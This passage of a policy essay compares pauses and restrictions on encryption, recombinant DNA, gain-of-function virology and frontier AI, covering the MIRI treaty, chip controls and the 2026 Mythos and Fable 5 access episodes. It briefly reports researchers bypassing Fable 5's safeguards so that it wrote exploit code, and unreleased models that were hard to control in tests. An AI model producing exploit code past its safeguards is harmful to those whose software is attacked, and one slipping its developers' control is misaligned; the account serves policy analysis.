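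The encryption case is a much weaker guide to whether a restriction is worth attempting. Encryption mainly protects people, so its spread helped defenders more than attackers. The recipe for a deadly virus does not protect the people who receive it. The harm from a failure also differs. When the police failed to read messages in 486 wiretaps in 2025, the result was at worst a number of serious crimes, and detectives had other ways to pursue the suspects. If one failure could start a pandemic, a 28 per cent failure rate would be catastrophic, and even a rate of one in a million might be.

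The value of delay also depends on the technology. American controls kept strong encryption out of everyday products for several years, but most of that time was wasted because the main defence available was encryption itself. Delaying the spread of a biological weapon by a few years could allow time to make vaccines or improve air filtration in buildings. An imperfect control could therefore be worth imposing on a pathogen even if it would not be for encryption.

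Two of the failures would probably recur with a more dangerous technology. A voluntary system would be weak against the people it is meant to stop, because a terrorist has even less reason than a drug dealer to choose a product the government can access. Any secret entrance or central store of keys would also be a security risk, and thieves would have more reason to target it as the things it protects become more dangerous.

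Voluntary review of papers worked tolerably well in cryptography, but conditions there were unusually favorable. The field had a few dozen active researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the reviewing agency understood the subject at least as well as they did. Biology has far more researchers, as Sotos's count of authors showed. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) concluded that voluntary review was unlikely to suit other fields and recommended considering it only where similar conditions existed.

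## Pausing research: recombinant DNA, engineered viruses and proposals for AI

The cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA carried on with their research. In a *pause*, researchers stop a defined kind of work for a time and, unlike in a ban, say what would let them start again. Slowing down means continuing the work with more testing or fewer people, while restricting publication only limits who can read about experiments already done.

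A pause keeps a capability from everyone, so it appeals to people who fear domination as well as misuse. But it works only if nearly everyone joins, which is easiest to achieve when few people can do the work, others would notice them doing it, a stated condition will end the pause, and nobody gains much by carrying on alone. Biologists had most of these advantages in 1974, while AI developers have far fewer.

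### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, so a tumour virus gene copied this way might conceivably spread from a laboratory to the public.

In July 1974, a committee of eleven scientists chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to defer two types of experiment. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) describes the first as giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second as linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee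 admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. It helped that the committee included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and had the most to gain by continuing.

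In February 1975, about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
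|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | Most work with DNA from animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, bacteria that grow poorly elsewhere |
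| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste, bacteria rigorously tested for confinement |

Participants at the meeting continued to defer the riskiest experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Their most useful idea was to breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They thought this could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, and they promised to share the strains freely.

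They also wanted strict rules at first and looser ones as knowledge improved, and this largely happened. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978. By the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt. From 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

No known epidemic has come from this kind of gene-splicing. The original fears were probably exaggerated, since decades of work have been safe even under the looser rules. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. But nobody knew then how the experiments would turn out, and the full moratorium lasted only seven months.

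The participants at Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later applied genetic engineering to weapons. The moratorium held among scientists who published their work, but there was no way to check whether anyone else was observing it.

The public had little say either. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Shea credits the Asilomar statement with calming many public fears, but some evidently remained. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards.

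### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that his group had made a mutant H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, as The Scientist's *Deliberating Over Danger* recounts. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. News soon emerged of similar work by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin.

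NIH had funded both studies, and in December its advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing details before publication. The board feared both bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Removing details might hinder a terrorist, but it would not prevent a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and recommended by 12 votes to 6 publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. Both papers came out within months.

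The pause on experiments lasted until January 2013, about six times as long as the researchers had planned. They had set an end date before anyone had agreed what had to happen by then, and governments were still working out their rules when that date came. The biologists of 1974 had a better plan, which set a condition for resuming and included a meeting to decide whether they had met it.

### American funding rules since 2014

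In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the government stopped funding *gain-of-function* experiments that might make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such work.

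Officials had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 they questioned whether it applied to an NIH-funded project on bat coronaviruses, carried out partly in Wuhan, and accepted the researchers' argument that it didn't. NIH later said that the viruses in that project were too different from the one behind covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. Some dangerous results are also unexpected. Shea describes how, in 2000, Australian researchers accidentally created a mousepox virus that could infect vaccinated mice.

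The United States has since moved from a pause towards a ban. After a presidential order in May 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. A policy approved in July 2026 prohibits federal funding for such research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that researchers, institutions and funders must each attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories, and that an independent body will review potentially dangerous work. Existing projects that might fall under the ban remained paused while NIH wrote detailed requirements, according to its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

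Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the policy could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. That depends on whether the forbidden experiments produce knowledge that safer ones can't, a question virologists have argued over since 2011. Because the policy is a ban on funding, it gives the government little control over laboratories that take no federal money.

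### What pathogen rules cost

Permanent rules can burden research more than a short pause does. American controls on dangerous pathogens began after Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995. Congress tightened them after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Laboratories that handle these pathogens now have to register, and the government checks the background of everyone with access to them.

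Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effect in 2010. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules cover, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which they don't. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports their figures:

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
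| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend as *Klebsiella* research, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. But the rules can't explain all of it. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that Dias and colleagues could not match grants to particular papers. Morse, who helped to design the original rules, adds that Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding often buys less per dollar.

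The number of papers and researchers increased, so the rules did not stifle the field. Research also spread to more institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to concentrate in a few that acted as gatekeepers. This is encouraging for those who worry that licensing gives a small group control of a technology, though generous funding probably helped newcomers pay for the security and paperwork.

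The benefit is harder to measure. Registered laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010 and confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. However, investigators traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a federal laboratory, whose staff had legitimate access.

### Why rivals race

A company or country that pauses AI development might lose far more than the biologists who paused in 1974, who risked losing credit for a discovery. Suppose developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 100 in a disaster.

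If both pause until the work is safe, each has an even chance of winning the prize, for an expected payoff of 50. If only one continues, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster; otherwise, it wins the prize. Its expected payoff is 60 (80 from the prize minus 20 from the risk), while the other's is −20. If both continue, haste doubles the chance of disaster to 40 per cent, and each has an expected payoff of −10 (30 from the prize minus 40 from the risk).

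| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −20, B: 60 |
| **A continues** | A: 60, B: −20 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get −10, although both could have had 50.

The developers' beliefs about the danger can change this. If the chance of disaster were 30 per cent with one developer racing and 60 per cent with two, continuing alone would be worth only 40 to A, so A would prefer to pause if B did. A would also prefer to pause if B continued, because it would expect to lose 30 by pausing and 40 by racing. Persuading a rival that the danger is real can therefore help even if the rival doesn't come to care more about others.

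*Verification* lets each side check that the other has stopped. Under the original figures, if B would resume in time to compete after catching A cheating, then cheating is worth 60 to A if B misses it and −10 if B notices. A does better to keep its promise once the chance of detection exceeds one in seven. Inspectors don't need to be perfect, but they have to notice cheating early enough for the victim to catch up.

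A large lead also helps. If A is a year ahead, it can spend six months on safety and still finish first, even if B never slows down. If the extra safety work cuts the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, A's expected payoff is 90, compared with 60 if it rushes. The benefit disappears if A misjudges its lead or B steals its work.

In a 2016 model of an AI race, however, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks. Kreps overlooks this when arguing for a transparent race. It is safer for inspectors to report only whether a rival has stopped than to also reveal how close it is to winning.

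### A draft treaty for AI

The most detailed proposal for an AI pause came in November 2025 from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if it is built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that might last decades.

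The proposed treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for narrow purposes such as driving cars.

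Inspectors would enforce the limits by finding the chips. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, 16 such chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

This makes large training runs visible, but better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, by about threefold a year according to one estimate. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years and could escape monitoring entirely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the time to about 14 months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop research into more capable general AI as well.

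Research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He relies instead on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands. He guesses that criminalising their work would cut the research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. But AI companies are trying to automate this research, and an AI system that can do it is easier to copy and hide than a person.

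The treaty's conditions for ending the halt may include a record of solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) over several years, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are so demanding and so open to argument that the halt might in practice resemble a ban. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe to build, whereas the scientists at Asilomar could learn a good deal about their bacteria by testing them safely.

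### Would a halt concentrate power?

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse the tools in their treaty, which would centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence under little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt, they say, would give societies time to create institutions that could govern it. To limit misuse of the treaty, they suggest giving its enforcers narrow powers, making their work transparent and sharing control between countries.

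This is a strong answer if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. If it is far off, or if several competing companies would have it, the comparison favours the treaty much less. Barnett and Scher, who helped write the treaty, had been more cautious six months earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they rated four scenarios for the risk of locking in a bad regime. They rated the risk of a halt as medium, the same as that of light regulation, which they described as the default. They rated only an American national project to dominate AI as high. However, they think light regulation is unstable and could turn into such a project, which would partly reconcile the two judgements.

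An executive council of two governments, one of them a one-party state, would initially hold the power to decide. The checks on researchers could also become intrusive. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes lie detectors, undercover operations and monitoring software on work computers, though he thinks some may prove undesirable. In 1975, Ayres feared similar treatment for plutonium workers. In this case, the checks would apply to people whose work consists of ideas, and would have to last as long as the halt.

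The governments enforcing a halt could watch researchers and confiscate chips, but unless they cheated, they wouldn't have the most dangerous tool, a superintelligence they could use to rule everyone else. That makes a halt safer than a restriction that leaves one party with the technology.

### The option to stop

Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments that don't want to halt AI development now may lose the ability to do so later. He lists 15 ways this could happen and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

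His main reason is that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival that every copy is gone, and inspectors would have to watch clusters far smaller than those used for training. If a government waits to act until such a model proves the danger, it may be unable to contain that model.

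Barnett recommends preparing now by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and developing devices that show what chips are doing. These measures would not by themselves stop AI development. Like Winter and Bullock, he wants governments to keep their options open at a modest cost.

He concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and takes this as a reason to act early. But the same uncertainty would have been a reason to act at almost any time, and it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. His proposals also resemble Bostrom's idea of building surveillance in advance and leaving it switched off. A register of chips is much less intrusive than a camera round everyone's neck, but a future government could still use it to identify exactly which computers to seize.

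### Limits agreed between companies

Companies could also agree, without a treaty, to limit how capable their models may become and to let a developer pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The agreement would create a series of conditional pauses, with the advantage of stating in advance what would end each one.

Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that competing companies trust. Suppose they chose *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid models from scoring below a certain number.

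A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would cover only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so the limit would push laboratories towards this kind of training. Limits on computing have a similar flaw, because developers will improve whatever the agreed measure leaves out.

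American companies also face a legal obstacle to pausing together. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back better products, and a joint safety pause does that, whatever its motive. The biologists of 1974 didn't face this obstacle because they had no customers who could sue them.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying research can also lead to deaths. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would slow the search for a cure for cancer, and that scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk. Supporters of rapid AI development make the same argument on a larger scale, and Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would give up real benefits.

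About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, a pause with that effect would be worthwhile if it lasted less than about 13 years. If the pause reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the limit would be about 16 months.

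These numbers are guesses. Among other things, they leave out that narrow medical AI could save some of those lives during a halt, and that counting future generations would make extinction far worse. They still show why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about a pause lasting decades. A pause that long has to keep reducing the risk substantially to justify its length.

A pause by one country might not reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even an agreement between the United States and China would probably gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide. The new leader would be a developer that had chosen not to stop, and so quite possibly a less careful one. In that case, people would lose the benefits of faster progress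 and face greater danger.

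## Selective release and licensing: access to frontier AI models

The restrictions that American companies and officials placed on AI models in 2026 let developers keep the models they built, whereas a pause keeps a new capability from everyone, including developers. In *selective release*, a developer builds a model and chooses who may use it. In *licensing*, a developer needs the state's permission to release it.

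Selective release and licensing differ in who answers for a bad decision, and to whom. A company that controls access to its own model answers to its board, investors and customers, and to a court if it breaks a contract or a law. If it refuses to give a hospital access, the hospital usually has no right to an explanation or an appeal. A licensing agency in a democracy answers to the legislature that created it. A company that is refused a license can ask a court whether officials followed the rules, but this only helps if the company and the judge can read those rules.

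### A plan for lasting control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting AI that could help them make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. They take the control of enriched uranium as their model, and their plan has three parts:

- *Chip tracking.* Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. New built-in software could also let a chip estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable itself in the wrong country.
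- *Protection of weights.* Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against hackers and disloyal employees.
- *Safeguards.* Developers would make models that detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

They don't expect the chip software to be perfectly secure, only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. They also think China might cooperate, for the same reason the United States wants Russia to keep track of its uranium. This is plausible for chips, since neither government gains from arming terrorists.

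The safeguards are the weakest part of the plan. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after its release. Chinese companies already publish the weights of models close to the frontier, so China would have to stop them from doing so.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the danger but not the remedy. Her argument starts from two trends. The cost of training the best model rises every year, while the cost of matching any particular earlier model falls quickly.

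A policy with a *frontier target* covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, even after more advanced models exist. Frontier models keep needing enormous computing clusters, which a government can monitor. A fixed capability may need such a cluster at first, but Toner says that a couple of years later it will often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop.

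Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone who owned land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more intrusive and less effective.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the rate of decline. Suppose an ability costs C to develop today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. A group with a budget of B can afford it after

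log(C/B) / log(r) years.

If C is $100 million and B is $100,000, the cost has to fall a thousandfold. That takes a little over six years if the cost falls threefold a year, the lower of the two estimates in the debate over an AI pause, and 20 months if it falls sixtyfold a year, the higher estimate.

However, a terrorist group doesn't need to develop its own model if somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable one. At the moment, this usually happens before the group could develop its own, so the delay gained by restricting access depends mainly on a few well-funded companies that release open-weight models, and very little on what terrorists can afford. If those companies agreed to hold back their most dangerous models, restriction might gain years instead of months, although the agreement would have to include China. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have a better case over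 the medium term than Toner's laptop example suggests.

Toner supports keeping new models private for a while to lengthen the adaptation buffer, which for her begins when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming. Developers can also lengthen it by testing earlier and better, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a weapon. She objects to promising that the restriction will last forever, because officials who tried to keep that promise would need ever more surveillance.

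She has found that many people who call for non-proliferation want only a delay of a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control. Her argument does not extend to loss of control because, she says, people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

### What chip export controls can do

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Whether this makes sense depends on the target:

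| | Frontier target | Fixed-capability target |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Limit who can train the most advanced models | Keep one dangerous ability from everybody who might misuse it |
| Chips needed | Possibly hundreds of thousands | Many at first, later a handful |
| Cost over time | Rises | Falls quickly |
| Likely effect of export controls | Fewer rivals at the frontier | A short delay at best |

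Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build the largest clusters. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly accept chip controls as a modest way to preserve a national lead, but doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from the public.

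The two targets partly overlap, because the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and need chips too. Suppose one of them has a fifth of the leader's computing power and has to wait for better methods to make up the difference. The wait is about 18 months if methods improve threefold per year, and less than five months if they improve sixtyfold. Export controls may therefore delay when a terrorist can download a given model, though they can't take away a model he already has.

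Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that chip exports are hard to undo. If the American military comes to depend on AI and chips are scarce, officials may regret sales they approved years earlier. They suggest letting allies build freely while limiting large exports elsewhere, especially to places in Southeast Asia where the real users are likely to be Chinese developers. They also warn that limiting exports too much could leave the United States with more chips than it has the electricity to run.

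### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. The latest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, covers hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced it in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

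| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Overall scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Overall scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry | October | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

The lag in hacking ability matters most for misuse, and it is longer than the overall lag of the best open-weight model. All these figures compare released models. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and withholds the model for several months, defenders could have that much more time, provided someone tells them about the ability.

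The lag between open-weight and closed models may also be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolates a long way from a short trend, and Mozilla advocates open software, but the estimate is still a reason not to plan on always having six months' warning before open-weight models match closed ones.

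### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best example of selective release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

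Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

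In practice, this gave the partners an adaptation buffer. Anthropic reported in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model.

Anthropic alone picked the defenders, which was the weakness of the arrangement. Most of the launch partners were very large American companies, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. A smaller company that wanted access had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. In October it replaced the original scheme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This is fairer, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

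### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directed officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and would work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model.

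The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part. It also warns that hackers would have good reason to attack federal systems that store sensitive details of many companies' models.

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a more advanced model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer. On 12 June, the company received a letter barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

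The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the letter.

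Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, so that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

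Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and outsiders can't repeat the test without Amazon's report. But the government has published no evidence against the result. If Anthropic is right, the ban deprived the public of a model to keep attackers from getting something they could already download.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 26 June officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as writing that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security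 risks and to cooperate with the government. Both models were available again on 1 July.

A licence requirement took two models off the market ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. The requirement and the order are legally compatible because the disclaimer limits only its own part of the order and leaves export-control law untouched. A developer who had relied on the order's spirit would still have been unpleasantly surprised.

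### Who limited GPT-5.6?

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners approved by the government. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

On 26 June, OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the roughly 20 companies involved. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because the restrictions kept the best tools from the public and from people defending computer systems.

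The limits ended in early July. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denies that the government had given its approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official says release decisions are entirely up to the companies.

This informal arrangement combines the faults of selective release and licensing. A company shut out of the preview could complain to OpenAI, which would point to the government's request, or to the White House, which would reply that OpenAI had decided. Because the state had officially made no decision, courts also had little to review.

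### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published, and reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

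The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and soon received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. In early November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

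It is reasonable to keep the exact tests secret, because developers who knew them could train their models to score just below the threshold. But that does not justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers or how a developer can challenge a result. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks whether it even allows American companies to share their models with allied governments.

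### Early control and arbitrary control

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that developers could not know the standards they had to meet. In July he joined OpenAI, one of the companies concerned. The Cato Institute objected that such a system gives officials unchecked discretion. An official who can stop any release without giving reasons can also reward friends and punish critics, whether or not anyone did so in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that Anthropic and the administration had often clashed, and that passing such a test may depend as much on good relations as on safety.

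Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It has since begun working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft one part of such a process, a scale for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Under the draft, the rating depends on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily others could discover it. The flaw that Amazon found would presumably score low on the first criterion.

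Defenders of early control think that a rough measure now is better than a careful one after a disaster. They can argue that a mistaken ban costs a few weeks of lost business, but nobody can recall a dangerous model. The argument is good for open-weight models and stolen weights, but much weaker for Fable 5, which ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Anthropic could change the model's safeguards or switch it off at any time, as it did within hours of receiving the letter. An attacker might have done damage while the government waited, but the government could still have acted.

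A better version of the argument is to build the procedure early rather than impose the ban early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has most of the government's expertise, to run voluntary reviews and prepare special tests for open-weight models. If no such tests exist when a frightening model appears, they expect the intelligence agencies to take over and demand a ban. They also fear that developers who discover a danger will keep quiet about it if disclosure is likely to lead to an arbitrary shutdown. The June ban makes that fear more credible, since it followed from a flaw that one of Anthropic's own partners had found.

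### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

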